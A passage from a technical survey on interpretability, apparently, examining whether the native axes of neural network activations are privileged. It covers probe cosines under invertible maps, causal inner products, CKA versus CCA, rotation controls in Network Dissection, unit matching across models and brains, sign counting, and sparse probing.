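The shear used above can change the cosine of the angle between two probes' weight vectors without changing either probe's score on any input. Researchers often compare probes by this cosine, and treat a value near zero as a sign that the two properties are unrelated. Before the shear, probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. After it, the weights that give the same scores are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), with a cosine of −0.71. The shear also changes a step of (1, 0) in activation space to (1, 1) and leaves a step of (0, 1) unchanged, so the cosine between the steps goes from 0 to +0.71.

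The cosine between two vectors depends on the inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. The ordinary dot product is one choice, but u·Mv is also an inner product for any symmetric positive definite matrix M, and changing M can change the angle between the same two vectors.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured this effect on cosines between hidden vectors rather than between probes. Cain applied an invertible map to the hidden layer of a small digit classifier and built the inverse into the next layer's weights, so every prediction stayed the same. The cosines changed by 0.13 on average. Each input's lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had an average overlap of 0.72, measured as the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists. An overlap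 of 0.72 between two lists of ten means that fewer than two neighbours in ten changed, not roughly 28% as Cain interprets it. In a convolutional network for small photographs, the neighbour overlap was about the same, but the cosines changed by only 0.05. Because Cain chose these maps, the experiments show that cosines can change without affecting behaviour, but not that they differ this much between trained networks.

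In some parts of a transformer, the architecture rules out using the ordinary dot product to support claims about the model's function. An attention layer compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector by taking their dot product. Yao and colleagues point out that multiplying all queries by any invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose doesn't change what the model computes. The cosine between two queries therefore depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights the model has. The same change has no effect on the residual stream, so it gives no reason to distrust cosines there.

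One remedy is to compute the inner product from the data. Cain discusses whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. For probe weights, this amounts to replacing w₁·w₂ with w₁·Σw₂, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The resulting cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the data. It stays the same under any invertible linear map of the activations, because the scores don't change when the probe weights are adjusted to match. However, it depends on the choice of inputs. If most of the French texts in a dataset are about men, a probe for French and a probe for male subjects will look similar even if the model handles language and gender separately.

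Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, look for an inner product based on meaning instead. In their set-up, the probability that a language model assigns to the word y after a text x is proportional to exp(h(x)·γ(y)), where h(x) is the final hidden vector and γ(y) is a vector for the word. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every hidden vector by (A⁻¹)ᵀ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The training objective depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it does not single out an inner product.

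Park and colleagues therefore add their own principle, that the directions for any two causally separable concepts should be at right angles. They call an inner product that satisfies this principle a causal inner product. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but the changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not.

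Checking every pair of concepts would be impractical, so they assume that in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, separable concepts are statistically independent. They use the vocabulary rather than ordinary text because ordinary text may well contain the kind of correlation that troubles the data-based remedy. They also assume that a causal inner product exists, and that d mutually separable concepts have directions that form a basis of the space. This leads to a family of inner products, of which they choose the simplest,

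⟨u, v⟩ = u·Cov(γ)⁻¹v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. An invertible change of coordinates alters this matrix in just the way needed to keep ⟨u, v⟩ the same. The inner product also brings together the two kinds of object that the shear pulled apart, because the direction that measures a concept now coincides with the step that changes it. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the causal inner product in this way, to put text vectors and word vectors in one space.

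Park and colleagues acknowledge that the choice within the family of inner products is arbitrary. Requiring separable concepts to be at right angles leaves d numbers free, or 4,096 in a model of that width, and the researchers have no principle for setting them. They report evidence from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 that the inner product respects the structure of meaning. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, argues that the right angles appear practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't. In a space this large, even random directions would be expected to be nearly at right angles. Right angles between separable concepts would be much stronger evidence if inseparable concepts were clearly not at right angles.

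### The case against ignoring stretches

People who compare whole representations, rather than probe them for one property, have argued about the same choice. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds weighted sums of units in each of two networks that correlate as strongly as possible. Like an unpenalised probe, it gives the same result after any invertible linear map. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) accept that the next layer can compensate for such a map, but they think a measure that ignores all such maps discards too much.

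A theorem shows that similarity measures unaffected by invertible linear maps can fail to distinguish representations of a small dataset. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and the activation vectors are linearly independent, such a map can turn them into any other independent set of the same size, so the measure must give every such representation the same score. This would happen with 3,000 inputs in a layer of 4,096 units. An unpenalised probe fitted on those inputs has a related problem, because many weight vectors fit any labels perfectly. If the solver takes the shortest one, distances and angles affect the probe's accuracy on new inputs even without a penalty.

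Kornblith and colleagues also argue that training depends on scale. Even for a linear model, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Stretching the inputs, unlike rotating them, changes that order. Stopping a probe's training early therefore has an effect much like a penalty. They add that networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components, the directions of greatest variation. If so, the extreme stretches that Lee and Kondor's theorem allows may be uncommon in practice, and a measure that ignores stretching would miss something the networks have in common.

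Kornblith and colleagues propose centred kernel alignment (CKA) as an alternative. For each network, CKA subtracts the mean activation and tabulates the dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs. It then measures how closely the two networks' tables agree. Rotations and uniform rescaling leave the result unchanged, but other stretches alter it. Kornblith and colleagues report that CKA matched corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starts, which earlier measures failed to do. This is good evidence that trained networks share some geometry in the strict sense.

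To illustrate the trade-off, suppose one network has two uncorrelated units, each with variance 1. Another network has the same units, but the second unit has been altered in some way, and a researcher probes this network for that unit's original value.

| Second unit in the second network | R², no penalty | R², ridge with λ = 0.01 | CCA (mean squared correlation) | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 0.9999 | 1 | 1 |
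| Shrunk a hundredfold | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

Shrinking the unit does not change the results of the unpenalised probe or CCA, but CKA gives effectively the same score as if the unit were dead. CKA is therefore misleading about whether the information is present, while CCA is misleading about what dominates the representation.

Harvey and colleagues show that this resemblance between probes and similarity measures is exact. They fit the best linear decoder to each network for the same target, take the inner product of the two sets of outputs, and average over random targets. The normalised average is a CCA score if the fit penalises only the size of the decoder's outputs, and CKA if it penalises only the size of the weights. Mixtures of the two penalties give a continuous range of measures in between. The dispute over which maps to ignore thus becomes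 a question of how heavily to penalise large weights. That can at least be discussed for a particular system that uses the activations, such as the next layer or a brain area with limited resources for building strong synapses.

Others doubt that either class of maps is the right one. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that batch normalisation, a common step that rescales units, is an invertible linear map that changes a network's behaviour, so it's unclear why a measure should ignore it. The behaviour would stay the same if the following weights absorbed the inverse, as they do in Cain's experiments. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) objects that even a measure that ignores only rotations may ignore too much. Shuffling the pixels of an image is an orthogonal map, so it leaves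 CKA unchanged, but it destroys the spatial layout that a vision network relies on. Conversely, deleting misleading coordinates is not invertible, but it may leave a representation just as useful.

Harvey and colleagues also work out how far the strict kind of geometry constrains what linear decoders can extract. They use the Procrustes distance, which is the distance left between two clouds of points after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. If this distance is small for suitably normalised representations, the best decoders must give similar outputs on average. The reverse holds only when the difference between the two tables of dot products is concentrated in a few dimensions. When the difference is spread over many dimensions, two networks' representations can give nearly the same decoded outputs and still have quite different shapes.

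## Rotating the axes of vision networks

The rotation control for image classifiers grew out of a 2013 claim by Szegedy and colleagues. Researchers commonly interpreted a unit by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for a theme. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random directions in a layer's activation space and found themes that seemed just as clear. They concluded that there was "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of those units. If so, the native basis would not be privileged, and a unit that seemed to detect dogs would be no more special than any other direction.

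### Counting concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a count instead of judging by eye. They assembled a large set of images labelled for 1,197 visual concepts, including colours, textures, materials, objects, parts of objects and whole scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark the pixels that show them.

The networks are convolutional, so each unit applies the same filter at every position in an image and produces a map of activations instead of a single number. An activation vector here belongs to one position in one image.

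To score a unit, the method finds the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, across all positions and images. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the image, marks the area above the threshold, and compares this with the area labelled as, for example, "lamp". The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that is both marked and labelled divided by the area that is marked, labelled or both. A unit counts as a lamp detector if its IoU for lamps exceeds 0.04. A unit that passes for several concepts is counted only for the one with the highest IoU. The result for a layer is the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

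The threshold for calling a unit a detector is low. If lamps covered 0.5% of the image area, the same share as the unit's marked area, an IoU of 0.04 would require only about 8% of the marked area to fall on lamps, though that is still well above the 0.5% expected by chance. Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the labels fitted. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic ones.

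This procedure involves no training on the labels and evaluates each unit separately. The count is therefore an axis-sensitive readout, like the best single unit in the earlier example with 4,096 units, but it covers many concepts at once.

### Partial rotations of AlexNet

Bau and colleagues rotated the activations of conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. They drew a random rotation Q, multiplied the activations of the layer's 256 units by Q at each position, and treated each of the 256 resulting mixtures as a unit.

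They also made smaller rotations, written Q^α, with α between 0 and 1. Any rotation of a 256-dimensional space consists of turns in 128 mutually orthogonal planes, each by its own angle. The Schur decomposition finds these planes. Q^α turns each plane by α times its full angle, so α = 0 leaves the native axes unchanged and α = 1 gives Q. For a random Q of this size, each axis has turned by about 50 degrees at α = 0.5 and about 90 degrees at α = 1.

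The number of concepts with a detector fell as α grew, and at α = 1 it was 80% lower than on the native axes. If random directions were as interpretable as units, rotation might have changed which concepts had detectors, but the number of such concepts should have stayed about the same.

Some concepts have a detector even on random axes, so the remaining 20% is the baseline for the native count.

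Rotating the activations does not affect how well the network can classify scenes. If g stands for the layers above conv5, computing g(Qᵀr) from the rotated activations r undoes the rotation and gives the same outputs as the original network.

In a longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on 365 kinds of scene and the other on objects. The count fell in both, and it fell further in the scene network, which had more interpretable units to begin with.

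The follow-up also suggests why Szegedy and colleagues reached a different conclusion. For five concepts, Zhou and colleagues compared the best single unit with the best detector on the rotated axes. The top images for the rotated "head" detector looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the single unit's. The few images that activate a direction most strongly are therefore weak evidence of how it responds to other images, even when they look consistent.

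### Retraining the upper layers

The argument that discriminative power is unchanged relies on knowing Q, because g(Qᵀr) is a realigned readout. Zhou and colleagues also tested a refitted readout. They froze the layers of the AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene up to pool5, the step that shrinks the maps from conv5. They then retrained the three layers above it from new random weights, once on the original pool5 activations and once on randomly rotated ones.

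| Upper layers | Input from pool5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| As originally trained | Original | 50.3% |
| Retrained | Original | 51.9% |
| Retrained | Rotated | 51.7% |

Retraining alone accounts for the improvement over 50.3%, so the fair comparison is between 51.9% and 51.7%. That 0.2-point gap could come from the random starting weights. Even if the gap is real, it is tiny compared with the 80% fall in the number of concepts.

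The near-equal performance was expected, as with any refit, because the first retrained layer can absorb the rotation into its weights. It is informative about the axes only when considered together with the concept count.

After rotation, the number of concepts matched to individual units fell sharply, but the retrained layers kept their accuracy. The rotation therefore preserved the information for a readout that can combine units, while a readout limited to one unit at a time lost most of the concepts. If the concepts had lain along directions unrelated to the units, the count would have stayed roughly level. The information is in the arrangement of the activations, and training has also placed an unusual amount of it along the native axes.

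The retrained layers include nonlinear steps, so they are not a linear probe, and they were trained to recognise scenes rather than lamps or heads. The argument about a linear probe trained to find lamps therefore relies on the algebra given earlier.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar separation without rotating the axes themselves. They trained a version of AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales the activations during training. It was about as accurate as the ordinary version, at 50.5% against 50.0%, but had markedly fewer interpretable units. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes as it learns. That can't fully explain the result, because ResNet, which had the most detected concepts of the architectures they compared, also uses batch normalisation, though its layers are much wider than AlexNet's.

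### Layers where rotation does no harm

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, looked for the cause in the activation function. Many vision networks use ReLU, which sets negative activations to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Godfrey and colleagues asked which invertible matrices, applied before an activation function, can be cancelled by another matrix applied after it. For ReLU, only matrices that reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number qualify. Without an activation function, every invertible matrix does.

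A rotation usually fails this test because it changes which values ReLU sets to zero. For example, two inputs might have activations (3, 1) and (3, 2), which pass through ReLU unchanged. A quarter turn makes them (−1, 3) and (−2, 3), and ReLU then maps both to (0, 3), so every later layer receives the same values for both inputs.

Godfrey and colleagues checked this on a five-layer network for classifying small photographs. They transformed the activations just before a ReLU, froze the network up to that point, and trained the remaining layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the training data). Random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than random reorderings combined with positive rescaling. This is consistent with the retraining test on AlexNet, where the rotation came after the ReLU and so destroyed no information. A rotation control therefore needs to rotate the activations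 the probe reads, with no nonlinear step between the rotation and the probe.

If the axes are special because of ReLU, Network Dissection should give a different result where there is no ReLU. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All three are built from residual blocks. Each block adds its output to its input, much as the layers of a transformer add to the residual stream.

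| Network | ReLU after the addition? | Interpretable units as rotation increases |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | Fewer |
| ResNet-50, modified and retrained | No | About the same |
| ConvNeXt | No | More |

The unmodified ResNet-50 behaved like AlexNet. With the ReLU removed, its native axes did no better than random ones, as the symmetry argument predicts. ConvNeXt, a more recent design, gained interpretable units under rotation, which is harder to explain. A convolutional layer inside a residual block of the modified ResNet-50 also gained them.

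If the axes were arbitrary, rotating them would not change the share of interpretable units. Here the share increases, so the native axes seem to differ systematically from random directions, matching human concepts less well. One possible reason is how the study measured interpretability. Godfrey and colleagues plotted the share of units that match any concept, whereas Bau and colleagues counted distinct concepts. If one strong direction in a layer corresponds to sky, for example, a rotation mixes it into many axes. Several of those axes might then pass as sky detectors, which would raise the share of interpretable units without adding any concepts.

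The networks without the final ReLU also had far fewer interpretable units on any axes, so a rotation could remove fewer of them. Even so, comparing the two versions of ResNet-50 gives fairly strong evidence that the activation function matters, because the two differ in little else. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) supports the same view with a different measure. It designed activation functions that single out directions other than the units, and found that activations clustered around those directions rather than the native axes.

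### Matching units between systems

Network Dissection can only find concepts that someone has labelled, so a unit that responds consistently to something the dataset has no label for would count as uninterpretable. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) avoided the need for labels by comparing one system's units with another's. They presented the work at a conference in 2025 and published the full paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

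If axes are arbitrary, two networks trained separately would settle on the same ones only by chance, even if they share a geometry. De Varda and colleagues, who later used the same score on language models, describe the procedure. It starts with the responses of two systems, X and Y, to the same set of images or sounds.

The researcher uses part of the set of images or sounds to match units. For each unit in Y, the researcher finds the unit in X whose responses correlate most strongly with its own, whether positively or negatively. Several units in Y may share a match in X, so the systems can differ in size. Keeping the pairs fixed, the researcher then computes each pair's correlation on the rest of the set, flipping its sign if the original match was negative. The score is the average of these values over all the units in Y.

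As a control, the researcher then rotates X by Q^α, the same kind of partial rotation as in Network Dissection, and matches the units again from scratch. The new score measures how well Y's units match axes with the same geometry but a different orientation. An optimiser can also search for the rotation of X that gives the highest score, as an estimated ceiling. Arbitrary axes would score about the same as random ones, and fully shared axes would reach the ceiling.

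For example, suppose X and Y are identical and each has two uncorrelated units with equal variance. Each unit correlates perfectly with its counterpart, so the score is 1. Rotating X by 45 degrees makes each new axis an equal mixture of the two units, and the best correlation for either unit in Y falls to 0.71. CKA, the similarity measure discussed earlier, would be 1 in both cases because rotations don't change it.

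The size of the drop also depends on how similar the units are. If the two units in the example had a correlation of 0.8, the score after the rotation would be 0.95 instead of 0.71, because the average of two similar units still resembles both. The drop can therefore be small even when two systems share their axes exactly. This makes it risky to compare raw drops between kinds of network, and is a good reason to look at the ceiling as well.

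Khosla and colleagues applied their methods to several types of brain recording and to deep convolutional networks trained on natural images and sounds. They found consistent axes between individual brains, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks that handle the same sense. According to de Varda and colleagues' summary of the results, the native axes of vision networks, audition networks and sensory cortex matched across systems reliably better than randomly rotated axes did. The match was also much closer to the ceiling in convolutional networks and human perceptual cortex than it is in language models.

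De Varda and colleagues distinguish recurring axes from meaningful ones. Two networks could share an axis that corresponds to nothing a person would name. Network Dissection provides evidence that the axes of some vision networks line up with human concepts, and unit matching provides evidence that such axes recur. Agreement between networks and brains is especially informative because it makes a quirk of one architecture or set of labels an unlikely explanation for the axes. But much of the brain data comes from scans, where each "unit" is a voxel, a small block of tissue containing many neurons, so shared voxel axes need not imply that individual neurons match.

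Khosla and colleagues also report that the native axes require fewer active neurons and less wiring to whatever reads from them, and that they generalise better under biologically realistic constraints. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025), Srivastava, Williams and colleagues tested whether the axes help a network do its task. They trained 180 networks to classify small photographs while pushing one layer either towards the axes of a reference network or away from them. For every layer they tried, the networks pushed towards the reference axes were more accurate, and the gap was wider in deeper layers.

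It isn't clear that the axes caused this gap. SoftMatch, the alignment measure that Srivastava and colleagues used, depends on the geometry of a whole layer as well as on its individual units. A network pushed away from the reference may therefore have lost a useful geometry along with the axes. A cleaner comparison would keep the geometry the same and change only the axes.

Research on human visual cortex also gives a reason for caution about the agreement between brains. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* found that people share many dimensions of brain activity, but that most of them appear only after each person's data is rotated separately. Without these rotations, the shared structure was limited to roughly the ten dimensions with the most variance. The study aligned brains by anatomy, and it acknowledges that a better alignment might reveal more. Unit matching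 is more flexible because it can pair a voxel with one anywhere in the other brain.

The two findings may also concern different parts of the same representation. A correlation between two units depends mostly on the dimensions that vary most, so a few dominant dimensions that lie along the same axes in every brain could produce a high matching score. The many weaker dimensions could point in different directions in each brain without changing the score much.

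## Rotating the axes of language models

No activation function acts on the axes of a transformer's residual stream. If language models behave like the vision networks, those axes should therefore be arbitrary, unless something else in training gives them a special role.

De Varda and colleagues tested this on 12 language models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Three were Mamba models, which have a residual stream but no attention layers. For each target, the researchers computed the unit-matching score described earlier, an average correlation on held-out data, on the native axes, on randomly rotated axes and on axes that an optimiser had rotated to maximise the score.

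They averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. They excluded the first token, and the last one if it was punctuation or a special token, because activations there were often orders of magnitude larger than elsewhere and had inflated the results.

### Native axes against rotated ones

One set of targets came from other language models. De Varda and colleagues ran 627 sentences through every model and compared Pythia-160M, a small open model, with each of the other 11 and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed. The average score was 0.27 on the native axes and 0.25 on random ones. The difference was positive in all 12 pairs and averaged 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). The two Pythias had the highest score of any pair, 0.30, but rotation reduced it by about as much as it did for pairs with different architectures.

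Another set of targets came from brain scans of nine people who had read the same sentences in two experiments. Each voxel in their language regions was a target. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, and all 12 models scored lower after rotation in both experiments. The correlations are small partly because the scans are noisy. The agreement between repeated scans suggests that even a perfect prediction of a voxel's response would reach a correlation of only about 0.5.

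The remaining targets were linguistic features. Some were yes-or-no labels, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether caterpillars are "insects" rather than "gems". Others were people's ratings of 13,372 words, such as how strongly a word relates to each of the senses or how pleasant it is.

| Feature | Native score minus random score | Models with a higher native score | Score after optimal rotation |
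|---|---|---|---|
| Endings of made-up words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammar (average of 12 tasks) | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

Within the grammar tasks, the native axes seemed to have a bigger advantage for irregular forms and agreement than for purely structural contrasts. The average difference was positive for all 12 tasks, but statistically significant for only eight.

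### What a small, consistent difference supports

If the axes were arbitrary, the expected difference would be zero for every target, so even a small difference is enough to reject that claim if it is reliable. The result held in all 12 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because every pair includes Pythia-160M and four of the models are GPT-2s of different sizes. Counting each family once gives six out of six, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The brain and feature results support the same conclusion, and the average difference was positive at all four depths that de Varda and colleagues checked for each target. Together, these results are convincing evidence that the axes are not arbitrary.

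Their most striking statistic, a p-value below 10⁻⁶⁰ for the steady decline in model-to-model scores as the rotation increases, adds little to this. The test treats 11 points on each smooth curve as if they were separate observations, and a smooth curve can easily decline steadily by chance.

The difference is too small to justify reading units one at a time. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variance, compared with 6% for a correlation of 0.25. For features with yes-or-no labels, the best unit is roughly one to three percentage points more accurate on the native axes than on the rotated ones, if its activations follow a bell curve within each class.

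It's harder to say how many axes are privileged, because an average gain of 0.021 could mean that every unit gains 0.021, or that one unit in 20 gains 0.42 and the rest gain nothing. A researcher looking for interpretable units would find the second case much more useful.

The score of 0.25 on random axes is higher than it would be if activations varied equally in all directions. In that case, the best of 768 random axes, one for each unit in Pythia-160M, would correlate with a given target at only about 0.12, even if a linear probe could predict the target perfectly. The figure would be lower still for the many other models with more units. The higher score suggests that activations vary mostly along a few directions, and that many axes correlate with these directions. As in the earlier example of two correlated units, rotation would then lower the score only slightly, even if two systems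 shared exactly the same axes. The small drop may therefore understate how much they share.

Training seems to produce most of the effect. De Varda and colleagues followed five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, through 29 checkpoints, each time matching two models of the same size with different random seeds. Before training, the native advantage averaged 0.003, which they could not distinguish from zero. By the last checkpoint, it averaged 0.014 and had risen in all five sizes. The largest increase came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 steps.

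This growth did not simply follow the overall match between models. In the four larger sizes, the scores on native and random axes both peaked within about the first 2,000 steps, then fell and only partly recovered, while the gap between them slowly widened. The researchers suggest the Adam optimiser as one cause.

### The optimal rotation is a linear probe

De Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical" because the native score lies between the random score and the optimal one. For linguistic features, the native score is far below the optimum. For a single feature, however, this gap doesn't necessarily measure how far language models are from having meaningful axes.

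The matching score uses only the axis that correlates best with the feature, and a rotation can point that axis in any direction. Least squares finds the best direction because its weights maximise the correlation between prediction and target. The optimal score is therefore the correlation that a linear probe achieves, and the gap between the native and optimal scores is the gap between the best single unit and a probe on all units.

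In practice, the two are close but not identical. The optimiser may have missed the best direction because it started from the native axes, made at most 50 passes through the training data and kept the rotation that did best on a validation set.

A large gap thus shows that no single unit carries all the linearly available information about a feature. A small group of units may still share that information, as in the earlier worked example, so the gap doesn't show that the feature is independent of the axes. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that a feature can be confined to several native units, but they focus on features that are not.

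They also worried that comparing the native axes with the optimum was unfair, because each feature had its own rotation. So they fitted a single rotation to all 16 feature tasks together, and the scores changed by at most 0.015. This rules out the worry, but it is weak evidence that the model organises these features around a common set of axes. The 16 tasks involve only 23 separate labels or ratings, and even the smallest models have 768 axes, so one rotation can give each feature its own axis as long as the features' directions aren't too similar.

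The optimum is more informative when the target is another model, because a single rotation must then fit hundreds of units at once. The native axes score closer to the optimum for brain responses than for features. With all the language voxels included, the native score was about a third of the way from random to optimal in both experiments.

### Counting signs

Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims* makes a much bolder claim about the native axes, based on four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, two vision models and an audio model. It argues that each unit of the residual stream works like an independent binary switch. The sign of the unit's activation carries the content, and the size shows how confident the model is. If so, researchers need only the native axes, and "the rotation that autoencoders and probes learn buys almost nothing".

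The method involves no optimisation. Nalagatla ran every token in a model's vocabulary through the model on its own and recorded the sign of each unit. For a category such as animals, Nalagatla used 50 example tokens to identify units whose signs separated the examples from the rest of the vocabulary. Any other token's score was the share of these units that had the expected sign for that token. Across 175 categories, the average AUROC was between 0.975 and 0.993, depending on the model.

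A logistic regression probe raised the average AUROC from 0.981 to 0.9997. At 0.981, about 4,600 of the 248,000 tokens in the vocabulary (1.9%) outrank a typical member of the category, compared with about 75 tokens for the probe.

Even if the gain were zero, the success of sign counting would not show that the axes matter, because counting signs also works on random axes. Suppose that two activation vectors are separated by an angle θ, and both undergo the same random rotation. Each new coordinate is the dot product of the vector with a random direction. The two vectors get opposite signs on that coordinate when the plane perpendicular to the random direction passes between them, which happens with probability θ/180°. The expected share of matching signs is therefore

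1 − θ/180°.

Unrelated vectors, at 90 degrees, have the same sign on half their coordinates, and vectors 60 degrees apart have the same sign on two-thirds. The smallest of the four language models has 2,560 units, which makes the random error in this share only about one percentage point, so the 17-point difference is easy to detect. Counting matching signs on meaningless axes therefore estimates the angle between two vectors, which is a purely geometric quantity.

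Nalagatla counts only the units that separate a category well, but random axes can also separate a category well. If two members of a category typically have a cosine similarity of 0.5, at least 95% of the members will share a sign on about one in ten random axes, or 256 out of 2,560.

Nalagatla ran several controls, but none rotated the activations. Random sets of example tokens scored much lower than real categories, which shows that the categories are genuine. Untrained models also did poorly, so the structure comes from training. Scrambling the signs destroyed the model's predictions, but it would do so in any basis because it changes the direction of the activation vector.

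*The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026), a revised version of the study, contains the closest thing to a rotation control. The team trained small networks like those Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition, in which a hidden layer of 5 or 20 units stores more features than it has units. Counting signs detected 88–100% of the stored features, exactly as many as projecting the activations onto each feature's own direction. Nalagatla and colleagues conclude that signs are sufficient even when features share units.

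These networks also have no activation function on the hidden layer, and the same matrix writes to the layer and reads from it. Rotating that matrix leaves every output unchanged, so the architecture does not favour the units over other axes. Sign counting still succeeded, as the angle formula predicts.

The other evidence for independent switches has similar problems:

- **Weights of the trained probe.** Nalagatla calls these weights axis-aligned because 99.9% of them had the sign that the counting method expected, among units that separated a category well. Nalagatla and colleagues give a range of 91–98%, over 306 to 493 units per category. Agreement like this would be normal on any axes. Where the average activation of a category is well above that of other tokens, a probe usually gives the coordinate a positive weight. A probe that draws on hundreds of units is also far from axis-aligned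 in the usual sense of relying on a few.

- **A more flexible probe.** A network with a hidden layer of 128 units did no better than logistic regression, from which Nalagatla infers that combining units has no practical benefit. But logistic regression already combines units by adding them up. The comparison shows only that nonlinear combinations don't help.

- **Predictions from signs alone.** When Nalagatla replaced every number in the final hidden vector with its sign, the correct next token stayed among the top five candidates for 60–93% of prompts. On random axes, coordinates roughly follow a bell curve, and a vector of their signs has a cosine of about 0.80 with the original. Signs therefore preserve most of the direction in nearly any basis. If the units really were binary switches of equal strength, the cosine would be close to 1 on the native axes, which would be easy to check.

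- **Independence between units.** Knowing the sign of one unit gives almost no information about the sign of another, only 0.0014 bits on average in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. This corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.07. But small correlations add up over 2,560 units. If all the units had equal variance, the activations would vary about as much as if there were only 190 independent directions. Random axes would have similarly small correlations.

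An experiment on the running models provides better evidence that the categories affect their output. Nalagatla flipped the signs of a category's units near the output and measured the model's scores for words in that category. The scores fell by about 5 to 24 points for most categories, while flipping the same number of random units had a much smaller effect. This suggests the model uses the direction along which the category differs from other tokens. However, the scores changed only after Nalagatla flipped more than about 200 to 500 units. Flipping hundreds of suitable coordinates on rotated axes would also push the activations away from the category.

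A rotation control could still support part of the claim. The score of the best unit and the number of units that pass the selection threshold both depend on the axes. Given the results of de Varda and colleagues, the native axes would probably do somewhat better than random ones on these measures. The total count of matching signs is much less informative.

### Probes on a few units

In sparse probing, researchers fit a probe to k selected units and vary k, covering the range between the best single unit and the whole layer. Interest in individual units is older than transformers. De Varda and colleagues cite a 2017 study of a unit that tracked sentiment and a 2019 study of units that tracked grammatical number in recurrent networks. By 2023, researchers using sparse probes had reported units for particular human languages, programming languages and facts.

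Many such studies examine the MLP, a component of each transformer layer. The MLP applies an activation function to each of its units separately, which gives those units a privileged basis. De Varda and colleagues point out that their own results concern the residual stream instead. A small native advantage there is weak evidence about how interpretable MLP units are.

If a probe on 16 units is as accurate as one on the whole layer, then 16 units are enough to decode the property. This can detect codes that the best single unit misses. In the earlier worked example, with 4,096 units and a full probe at 97.7%, a probe on the best k units would have these accuracies:

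| Units in the probe | Signal on 16 units | Signal on all units | Either code after a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 51% | 55% |
| 4 | 84% | 52% | 59% |
| 16 | 97.7% | 55% | 65% |
| 256 | 97.7% | 69% | 87% |
| 4,096 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

The last column is the rotation control. The native curve rises far above it when 16 units share the signal, but when all units share the signal equally, the native curve stays below it until the probe includes nearly all of them. The native axes behave differently from rotated ones in both cases, but only the first case would interest someone looking for meaningful units.

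The table assumes that the researcher knows which units are best. In practice, researchers often rank units by how well each predicts the property alone, which can miss the most useful ones. Suppose that unit A is +1 or −1 depending on the property, plus noise with standard deviation 1. Unit B contains only that same noise. Unit C also carries the property at +1 or −1, with separate noise of standard deviation 2. Alone, A is 84% accurate, C is 69% and B is at chance. The two top-ranked units are therefore A and C, which together reach 87%. But A and B together reach 100%, because subtracting B from A cancels the noise.

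Here the shortcut makes a two-unit code look more spread out than it is. The opposite error occurs when activations vary along only a few directions. If a dataset's activations lie in a 50-dimensional subspace, almost any 50 units determine all the others, so a probe on those 50 can be as accurate as a probe on the whole layer. A researcher who finds that 50 units are enough might conclude that the model stores the property in those units, even though a probe on another 50 would have been just as accurate.

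A rotation control catches the second error, because 50 random axes would succeed too. It only partly corrects for the first, since a ranking may miss more on one set of axes than on another. For a fair comparison, the researcher has to repeat the whole procedure, including the ranking, on each rotated copy with the same number of labels. Likewise, a researcher who deletes selected units to see whether the model's behaviour changes should compare the result with deleting the same number of axes selected from a rotated copy, not with deleting random units.

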